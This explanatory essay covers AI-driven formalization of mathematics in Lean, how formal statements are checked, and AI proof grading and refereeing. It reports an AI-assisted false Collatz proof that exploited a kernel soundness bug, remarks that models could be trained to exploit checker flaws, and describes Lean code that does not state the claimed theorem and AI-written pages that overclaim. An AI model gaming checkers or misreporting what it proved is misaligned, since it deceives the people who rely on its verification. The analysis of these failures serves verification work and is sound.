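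Formal proofs used to trail the mathematics by decades. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* gives the example of the four color theorem, which was proved in 1976 but formalized only in 2005. It also quotes the QED manifesto, a 1993 call for large-scale formalization, which estimated that experts would need at most ten times as long to check mathematics by machine as a skilled mathematician needs to write it out. A common rule of thumb is about 40 hours per textbook page. Research papers usually take longer because they skip more steps.

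Large projects therefore depended on volunteers. For the prime number theorem, which describes how common the primes are, software engineers proved small pieces in a few spare hours at weekends. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), participants in a workshop led by Kontorovich then worked eight hours a day for five days to finish the remaining pieces.

Three AI projects in 2026 went much faster. The figures come from Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

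| Project | Date and running time | Lines of Lean | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math, Inc.) | February | About 120,000 | Supplied the published paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | August, 11 days | 13 million | Wrote the one-line goal and commented on priorities |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | October, 24 days | 43.1 million | Gave the agents a blueprint and directed them |

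An AI system overtook a human project to formalize the sphere-packing proofs. Maryna Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, had begun discussing a formal version of her proofs in 2023. In June 2025, their team opened a website that divided the 8-dimensional proof into small tasks for volunteers. Math, Inc. tested its system, Gauss, on that proof, and Gauss unexpectedly formalized all of it. The company then gave Gauss only the paper on 24 dimensions.

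Claude also overtook a human team on Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard's group at Imperial College London is funded until 2029 to formalize the proof, but this first phase would still assume several deep results from the 1980s. Claude proved everything down to the axioms, building on human work that included Mathlib and 106 files adapted from the Imperial project and an earlier one. In November, Quanta Magazine reported that Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, nearly nine times faster than in August.

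The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger theorem. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. At 40 hours a page, one person would need about 300 working years to formalize it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. Even if all of them had worked on each of the 24 days, their total would be only about three working years. This comparison leaves out the time spent preparing the blueprint and building the AI system, but that work would have to take almost 300 working years to cancel the saving.

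Companies have said little about cost. A commenter on Hacker News multiplied the six billion output tokens of the Fermat run by \$50 per million, the price of a comparable public model, and got about \$300,000, or roughly \$10 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the proof. The estimate leaves out the tokens that the agents read, and Anthropic's own costs may be well below its prices. Individuals can afford smaller jobs. In three days, Anthropic researchers using three personal subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

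Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. The Fermat proof is five times as long as Mathlib, but Mathlib covers far more of mathematics.

### How agents divide the work

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, helped to build. It organizes a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, and the work goes roughly as follows:

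1. Agents break the theorem into smaller statements and write each one in Lean, with a description in words so that others can find it.
2. Other agents check that each statement is true as written.
3. An agent picks an open statement and writes a proof, taking for granted the smaller statements that it depends on. It compiles the proof and repairs any errors until Lean accepts it.
4. The platform marks a statement as proved once it has a proof and so does everything below it in the tree.
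5. At the end, the team compiles all the pieces together from scratch.

An agent can use the smaller statements without their proofs, so dozens of agents can work at the same time. They can even prove the final theorem from the main statements it depends on before those are proved.

Repairs are often routine. On the ninth day, for example, Lean rejected a file because a term was ambiguous. The agent traced the error to the name Gamma, which Mathlib uses for both a well-known function and a family of groups, and replaced it with a more specific name.

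Reviewing statements before proving them saves effort, because an agent could spend days on a false one. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that it held, but another computed a case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. The agents were worse at planning. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

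After the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, the team still had to check that the separate proofs fit together. Each had compiled on its own, so a mistake in the links between them could have left a gap or a circular argument. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

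Suppose a company announces a theorem and adds that Lean has checked the proof. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing it, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

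Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

One incorrect way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version also requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

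People would notice this mistake quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, for example, the kernel would accept a proof of a few pages that Fermat essentially knew. Only somebody who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release come with Lean code, but Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases (13 percent) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects that the code for a result on the homotopy hypothesis doesn't state the main theorem either. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main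 theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

The published figures for this release are easy to confuse because they count different things:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | About 325 of 722 (45%) |
| Theorems with Lean code | About 290 |
| Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result | About 252 |
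| Families of results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 of 372 (42%) |

Quanta Magazine puts the share of results with formal proofs even lower, at about a third. To find out whether Lean has checked a particular paper, readers have to look at its code.

Stating a theorem correctly also requires correct definitions. When Mathlib already has them, people have little to read when checking the statement. The team behind the Fermat proof used a program called comparator to confirm that its final theorem matches a short reference statement that relies only on Mathlib, so mistakes in Claude's own definitions in the proof could not weaken the result.

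Many research topics are not yet in Mathlib. In November, a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof attempted, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including descriptions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those descriptions carefully. At a guessed rate of 100 lines an hour, an expert would need about 56 hours to check the classification statement and over 100 to check the Hodge conjecture statement. The earlier cost example allowed half a day for reading a statement, which would be far too little for either.

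Buzzard considers Axiom's proof of the classification theorem the best evidence that the definitions it uses are right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition so loose that it covered extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so people must still read the definitions.

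A second set of definitions would help. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves their sizes and simplicity. A proof that these groups match the ones in Axiom's list would make an error in either project much less likely. AI systems can also compare a formal statement with its source, but Jiang and colleagues note in their survey of formal mathematics that a good score from such a system doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing.

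People need to check a definition only once if everyone then uses the same version. This is a large part of Mathlib's value, because a theorem stated entirely using its definitions may take only minutes to read.

### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling the Fermat proof. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company let him use a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build takes almost six hours on such a machine and would take about three days on an eight-core computer with enough memory. Buzzard also isolates AI-written code from the rest of the computer, because the code could in theory delete files.

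A formal proof that compiles today may stop compiling after Lean or Mathlib is updated. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26 percent of its proof files changed and 19 percent needed individual repairs. Anyone who publishes a formal proof should therefore record which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs.

Code can also compile without proving its main theorem. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof and only gives a warning, and an author can add new axioms, including the theorem itself. A user can check for both problems by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation.

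Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. The security company found that Lean had two conflicting versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the requested position was impossibly distant, the logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program gave the entire original. The company used both results to prove that an empty text is not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual marks of approval. But the list included a fourth axiom, which makes Lean accept the results of compiled programs. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

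### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is harder to detect, because a false proof can then pass with a normal list of axioms. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it.

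According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), when the kernel processed a certain kind of definition, it built a simplified copy and checked that. The copy left out some unused parts, so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain an expression that made no sense. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

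The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version Kumar used had a different one, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. The proof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

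Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's design makes such failures more likely. Lean's kernel is fairly complex and has to check a complete record of every proof. In the older design that Paulson prefers, a program can create theorems only by applying a few basic rules, so it doesn't have to store the whole proof. Defenders of stored proofs say independent checkers can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which a recheck had caught an error that the original kernel missed.

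Such cases soon appeared. Within days, an AI system from OpenAI found several further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Lean (2026) describes in the notes for its September release. Nanoda's record on the four most serious faults is mixed:

| Fault | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of a definition (July) | An outdated version accepted the false proof because of a separate bug |
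| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | It rejected the false proofs |
| A missing check on whether something is a proposition | It accepted the false proof |
| An overflowing counter that corrupted memory | It was unaffected |

A second checker therefore helps, but two checkers can share a mistake, and an AI system can search for proofs that both wrongly accept. All four faults required deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in the normal way. They matter more for AI-written proofs, because training can teach a model to exploit them.

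Lean's developers have since added a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it relies on the original kernel, which checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also contain bugs, so the developers produced a version in another programming language, Rust. A false proof would now have to get past several quite different programs.

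The program Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says the current method of running outside kernels does not scale to tens of millions of lines. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion.

*The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages are written by AI models, applies Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Every kernel accepted all of them. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and eight theorems relied on a standard axiom, contrary to the descriptions on their pages. Agents compared the pages with the code and corrected 13 claims that went further than the proofs. The sample is small and the site was checking itself, but the results agree with Buzzard's audit in that mismatched statements were much more common than kernel failures.

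### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

A paper's written proof can still be wrong after the code has passed all four tests. Lean checks only the formal proof, and an AI system that gets stuck translating a written argument may replace it with a different one that works. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that this happened with OpenAI's result on fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

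If the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the theorem is still true. But a reader who wants to adapt a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked that step. To confirm that, someone would have to compare the paper with the code lemma by lemma, which takes far more work than comparing one statement.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can solve. Their examples of actual mistranslations are a better reason for caution, because the proof concerns the worst cases and doesn't show how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers. People have no general method for resolving every ambiguity either.

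### Whether to formalize everything quickly

Formalization is now so fast that some people want to formalize all of mathematics as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) share the long-term goal but think haste could do lasting damage. They argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. Mathematicians had no serious doubts about Fermat's Last Theorem or the sphere-packing theorems, so a formal proof is valuable mainly for what others can build with it.

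The sphere-packing project is their strongest example. Hariharan's team had a finished proof of the 8-dimensional theorem from Math, Inc. and tried to clean up its code, but found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. However, Gauss wrote that code in early 2026, and newer systems may write code that is easier to reuse.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has similar problems, which Claude itself listed when Anthropic asked:

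- About a fifth of the lines in its proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- The famous theorems it proves along the way cover only the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs.
- The published code has no comments to explain the mathematics.

Some of this follows from how the agents divided the work. Each agent could prove its own statement without reading the other proofs, so it often proved a lemma that another agent had already proved.

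Mathlib would not accept such code, and its reviewers are already overloaded, with more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI system has written for them. Buzzard is continuing with the Imperial project, which uses a more modern proof and aims for general results that others can reuse. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

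Supporters of rapid formalization emphasize correctness. Anthropic argues that formal proofs may be the only way for mathematicians to keep up with the volume of AI-generated results. Older papers also contain errors. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof of the classification, including one in the Unbalanced Group Theorem for which the team had to find a different argument. Quanta Magazine counts 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable. It also reports a formal check, completed in November, of Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. That proof runs to more than 500 pages, and an earlier version contained mistakes.

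Formalizing a paper can help its author even if the code is untidy and never used again. Google DeepMind formalized a large set of papers, including one from 2018 by Noam Zeilberger (Zeilberger 2026). The code revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma that the journal's referees had missed, and it also showed an easy fix. Zeilberger found the code somewhat sloppy but the project undeniably useful.

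The two sides are partly talking about different theorems. A formal proof that nobody can reuse adds very little when experts already trust the result, but it is valuable as a reliable check on a new AI-generated proof or a long paper that few people have read. Avigad and colleagues accept the value of such a check for OpenAI's fluid-flow result, where the Lean code removed most doubts about a written proof they call mostly incomprehensible.

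If agents can redo the Fermat proof in 30 hours, mathematicians also have less reason to hurry, since they lose little by waiting for better tools or discarding a poor version. Bad definitions would do more harm, because later theorems would depend on them. In May, Meta researchers claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but according to Quanta Magazine the result was full of errors. It therefore makes sense to formalize proofs quickly where their correctness is in doubt and to take more time over shared definitions.

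Avigad and colleagues also worry that a failed attempt could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and set the field back by decades. There is some evidence of discouragement. Gauss finished a part of the sphere-packing project that Hariharan's team had set aside for a student's undergraduate thesis. But both human projects carried on, so a setback of decades seems unlikely so far.

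Axiom has tried to answer the criticism about reuse. In November, it released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a single library of about 16 million lines that people and AI agents can use in new proofs. Links between the Lean code and the corresponding passages of the original make it easier to check whether the statements match. If other projects adopt the library, that would be good evidence that AI can write reusable mathematics at this scale, but one month after the release, it is too early to tell.

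## Checking proofs written in ordinary language

More than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October have no Lean code. Even where there is code, it doesn't show whether the theorem is new, whose ideas the proof uses, or whether the paper makes sense to a reader. People still have to check all of this, which mathematicians do mainly by refereeing each other's papers.

### What a referee does

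An editor who receives a paper usually sends it to one or two experts on its subject, who try to answer five questions:

- Is the proof correct?
- Is the result new?
- Does the paper credit the people whose ideas it uses?
- Is the result interesting enough for this journal?
- Can other specialists follow the text?

Checking correctness usually takes longest. In October, First Proof's reviewers spent about 1.3 expert-days on each of the 45 AI solutions, even though the problems have short human proofs. Long papers can take years. Twelve referees worked for about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, and then reported that they were 99 percent certain it was right.

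Referees could often recognize a hopeless paper quickly because its author misused standard terms or cited nothing relevant. But a language model writes like an expert even when its argument fails. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warns that such arguments are hard to distinguish from correct proofs and are putting increasing pressure on the current review system.

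One problem in First Proof's second batch was whether a certain family of geometric objects has a map that reverses containment, sending larger objects to smaller ones. An AI solution ended by stating, without any calculation, that its map did this. The statement reads like a routine remark. To reject it, a referee has to notice that it assumes what the solution was supposed to prove, and may then spend hours finding out whether it is true anyway. The author can paste the objection into a model and send back a new version the same day, which the referee then has to check too.

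### How well AI systems grade proofs

Language models read quickly and cheaply, so they could in principle do some of the checking. They used to be much worse at it than at solving problems. In 2025, Google's Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50 percent accurate when grading olympiad proofs.

The simplest AI grader is a model with a prompt that tells it to list the errors in a proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* compares this with a method that gives a proof the structure of formal code but keeps it in ordinary language:

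1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short blocks. Each block states what it assumes, what it concludes and why the conclusion follows. The model can also compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each block separately. It sees the statements of the other results that the block uses and takes them as correct.
3. In another call, the model goes through the complaints about all the blocks, drops trivial ones such as typos, and gives a verdict.
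4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

The rewriting helps because models tend to make more mistakes when they consider a long text at once. In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is false for {1, −2}. The model caught the error once both statements were in the same short block.

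On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both graders found about 90 percent of the wrong steps in eight runs, but the new method wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer steps than the other. Research papers were much harder to check. In 100 preprints with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected or acknowledged, both graders missed roughly 40 percent of the errors after eight runs, although the new method did better. Both also flagged several problems per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may have been real mistakes, since authors don't notice or report every one.

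The best test uses First Proof's referee reports, which explain what each error is as well as where it is. It consists of 16 AI solutions with 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the graders did roughly as follows:

| | Plain AI grader | Pseudo-formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 13 (54%) | 16 (66%) |
| Errors missed | 11 | 8 |
| False alarms | 4 | 5 |

About three in four complaints were therefore justified, enough to make the grader useful to an author who can check each one. But a grader that misses a third of the errors can't replace a referee. The test was also easier than ordinary refereeing in one respect, because the researchers kept only solutions on which all the referees agreed. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, too few to show how often the grader would reject a correct paper.

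### When the grader has the same blind spots

Running the graders more than once found almost no new errors, evidently because they missed mostly the same ones each time. The plain grader missed 46 percent of the First Proof errors in one run. If it missed errors at random, two runs would together miss only 21 percent (0.46 × 0.46). On the same assumption, two runs of pseudo-formalization would have found 88 percent, but all the extra runs together raised its rate only from 66 to 71 percent. Pseudo-formalization also reused one rewritten version of each proof, so any flaw in that version carried over to every run.

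Using the same model to write and grade a proof makes this worse. A model that has learned a false rule is likely to use it when writing and accept it when grading. Researchers call it a "cognitive well" when a grader misses the same basic mistake in a whole family of attempts. They got around it by checking each doubtful lemma in a fresh session, where the model could not see the rest of the argument.

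Authors who check their drafts with a grader also change what a journal receives. Suppose they write 100 papers, 30 of them wrong, and the grader catches 20 of those without rejecting any correct papers. The authors drop those 20 and submit the other 80, of which 10 are wrong. If the journal uses an equally accurate grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it should catch about seven of the ten. If it uses the same grader, it may catch none, in which case one in eight accepted papers will be wrong, even though the grader's measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

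This example is extreme, but in DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, most of the answers that Aletheia's own checker passed were also wrong. Journals should therefore prefer graders that differ from the models their authors use, and add other checks, such as testing formulas on small cases.

### Whose idea it was

A correct proof can still present somebody else's idea as new. Mathematicians raised this complaint about two of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, according to Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The proof about packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument that Steven Miller and a co-author had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as original. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

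The other complaint concerned the first group known not to be sofic. The key step in the proof combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom co-authored. But OpenAI's original announcement said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of its ten problems for at least a decade. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recounts telling two OpenAI researchers in writing that this claim was intellectually dishonest. One of them, Mark Sellke, basically agreed that it needed revising, and OpenAI changed the text.

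Another group theorist, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper on sofic groups and blamed the company's publicity for the misleading claim. Thom called the key step a really clever use of the earlier theorem. Miller's complaint is more serious because it is about the paper itself. Neither case shows that anyone meant to hide a source, but the company evidently announced the results before people who knew the literature had checked them.

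In both cases, mathematicians recognized their own work within days. Relying on them to do so takes little effort and can find missing citations in ten famous results, but it won't work as well for hundreds of results at once. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository that mathematicians set up after the October release, where specialists can add missing citations to OpenAI's manuscripts and clarify the proofs. OpenAI also changed its procedure. When it announced three more results on October 26, it had already handed them to experts it calls "shepherds" for completion, according to *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026).

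Some questions of credit can't be settled by reading papers. For months before the announcement, Thom had discussed the same techniques at length with ChatGPT, and these techniques were not the main approach to the problem. Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data or been accessible to the model as it worked. Sellke replied, "that did not happen." In a later dispute with other mathematicians, OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom accepts that the techniques were public and that the model's use of them proves nothing, but points out that only OpenAI has the records that could settle the question.

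The later dispute was about fluid flow, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the timeline. Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge had key results on related equations by August 15 and had a first proof checked in Lean a week later. OpenAI started its own run on September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were still turning the AI-written arguments into readable papers at that point. OpenAI announced its result on September 8. Buckmaster and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck disagree about what they said to each other in between.

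The team that stopped to make its proof readable lost the race to announce a result. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes the same pressure on a smaller scale. Harlev, a PhD student, used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks improving the proof with an advisor and worried that somebody else would publish first. An author who skips that work to publish sooner leaves referees with a proof that is harder to check.

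### How much more there is to check

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the number in September 2024. The previous doubling took eight years. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

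These figures cover all fields. Within mathematics, Harlev found that monthly arXiv submissions had almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected areas, such as combinatorics. Harlev doesn't know how many of the extra papers are worthless and how many exist because people now solve problems faster. Both kinds need refereeing if their authors send them to journals, though arXiv counts measure journal submissions only indirectly.

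Conferences in computer science publish more direct figures. In theoretical computer science, conferences referee papers much as journals do in mathematics. The organizers of STOC, one of the field's two leading conferences, compiled these numbers when they announced new rules for 2027:

| Conference | Submissions for 2026 | Submissions for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | About 800 | 1,200 to 1,600 expected |
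| SODA (algorithms) | – | 50% more than for 2026 |
| ITCS (theoretical computer science) | – | 66% more than for 2026 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 20,000 | 60,000 |

STOC's program committee has 99 members. If they split the papers equally, with one reader per paper, each member's share would rise from about 8 papers to between 12 and 16, though most papers need several readers.

ArXiv responded on October 1 by limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at a time, with rejected papers counting toward the limit (Avasthi, 2026). Avasthi objects that the number of hours volunteers can spare now determines how much science enters the record. That is a real drawback, but without a limit the same volunteers would have to spend less time on each paper. The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far, and it can't stop growth that comes from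 more people submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October.

STOC now limits each author to five papers. Authors can no longer be anonymous, because the organizers want them to stand behind their work. They must post each paper publicly, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers put the text into an AI system without breaching confidentiality. They must also send a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the paper, so that the committee can tell whether they understand it, a check similar to Tao's test for digestion.

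The video requirement is probably the most useful of these rules, since generating a proof is now much easier than explaining it. But making a video takes honest authors time, and someone with a good script could pass without being able to answer a question. Naming the authors may lead reviewers to favor famous people. Because STOC requires every paper to be on arXiv, the limits together mean that an author with five papers has to start posting months early or let co-authors post some of them.

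FOCS, the other leading conference, has not yet decided what to do. After a meeting on November 9, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio used *FOCS community survey* to ask researchers about similar rules. They also asked whether incomprehensible writing is enough reason to reject a strong result, whether papers written without AI need a different standard, and how to cope if AI systems improve substantially several times within one conference cycle. The survey is open until January 4, 2027, and its results won't be binding.

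Some machine-learning venues have moved faster. Harlev points to submission quotas at ICLR and the journal TMLR, which has also put more emphasis on clear writing when deciding what to accept.

### Asking authors and companies to do more

The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, had 2,616 signatories by June 19, less than three weeks after its publication. Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, give precise references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. The human authors remain responsible for every error and missing citation. If they can't trace where an idea came from, they should say so in the paper.

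These requests would save referees time, and most authors could easily follow them. But nobody enforces them, and authors who flood journals with unchecked papers are the least likely to comply. Alper and colleagues also insist that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed publications, which would give referees more work. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the declaration protects the culture of mathematics more than its values.

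The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) addresses the companies directly. OpenAI had approached some of AGMAI's nine members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. This origin made many people suspicious of the group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that the members take no payment and have signed nothing that limits what they can say, apart from confidentiality requirements.

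The group published its guidelines on September 29, after receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the first request is that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other people can't use. If they do so anyway, they should release the results promptly, search the literature for related ideas and pay for the work of understanding the proofs, with independent institutions distributing the money. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later, which allows a rough comparison with some of the other requests:

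| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The prompts for every result | Published the prompts for ten results |
| The time and computing cost of each result | Gave an average amount of computing |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Included some Lean code with 45% of the manuscripts |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it tried about 4,000 problems, but didn't list them |

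Publishing prompts, costs and failures would take a company little effort. It would make yields easier to calculate and help referees judge how much of a result came from a person's hint. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse, since rivals could learn from the prompts and the model's reasoning, but this reason hardly applies to a list of problems the model failed to solve.

Whether companies should stop private testing is a harder question. Mathematicians can't compete with a model they can't use, and a student may lose a thesis problem to it overnight. Capucci (2026), who likes the guidelines, says companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. But a halt would delay results that many people want, and if only one company stopped, its competitors would carry on. A halt would also relieve referees only temporarily, because models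 of similar strength soon become public. Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, thinks it is important to push back against the companies, but warns colleagues not to hope that this or a small change in publication rules will let their work stay much as it was.

### Requiring formal proofs

A journal could refuse to consider an AI-assisted theorem until its authors have a formal proof. This would remove nearly all false theorems before a referee saw them, and AI agents have made formalization far easier. A referee who trusts the theorem can read the paper for its ideas instead of looking for mistakes in every line.

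Such a rule would work best in areas where Mathlib already has the definitions, since referees would otherwise have to check new ones. It would also favor authors who can afford the computing. It wouldn't have prevented either of the complaints in August, because all ten results had Lean proofs.

The main professional proposals therefore don't require formal proofs in every case. Alper and colleagues ask for them where feasible and appropriate, and AGMAI wants companies to state clearly what they have and haven't formalized. At a Harvard summit in October, 32 mathematicians recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that authors remain responsible for their claims even when proofs are checked formally or by AI. A reasonable compromise would be to require formal proofs for long AI-written arguments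 that no author fully understands, since referees have the least basis for judging those.

### Letting AI systems referee

The case for AI refereeing is mostly that it saves experts time. A grader that misses a third of the errors can still save an expert a day's work if it finds a fatal one in a few minutes, and a person can usually confirm a specific error quickly. A report of no errors is much weaker evidence. If editors treated it as proof that a paper is correct, authors could revise their papers until the grader found nothing wrong, and the remaining errors would be the ones it can't detect.

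STOC's call for papers allows reviewers to use AI systems with the authors' consent but leaves people responsible for every review and decision. The organizers are also exploring private AI tools that authors could use before submitting. An AI grader is probably most useful at this stage, because authors know their own argument and can resolve a false alarm faster than a reviewer can. AI systems can also search for earlier versions of a result, although the missing citations in August suggest that experts still need to check these searches.

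### Changing what earns credit

All these measures deal with papers that people have already written. Harlev argues that the flood of papers comes from rewarding whoever solves a problem first. If one person uses AI to publish as many solutions as possible with minimal care, others have to do the same to compete for jobs, even if everyone would prefer to write fewer, better papers.

The Harvard summit recommended giving less weight to the first proof of a result, especially when an AI system can produce it easily. Hiring committees would give more credit for asking good questions, building shared resources and turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. This would reward work that referees must now do or demand from others. But committees can count theorems more easily than they can judge an explanation, and a young mathematician who slows down before the rules change may lose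 a job to somebody who didn't. Harlev therefore wants each committee and journal to announce its own criteria now, without waiting for the whole profession to agree.

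## What mathematicians report from working with AI

In the large runs on open problems, people mostly chose the problem, wrote a prompt and checked the answer. A mathematician who uses AI in everyday research usually stays involved throughout, giving hints, reading what comes back and deciding what to try next. *The Agentic Researcher* distinguishes five levels of AI involvement:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the researcher does |
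|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical | Nothing | Everything |
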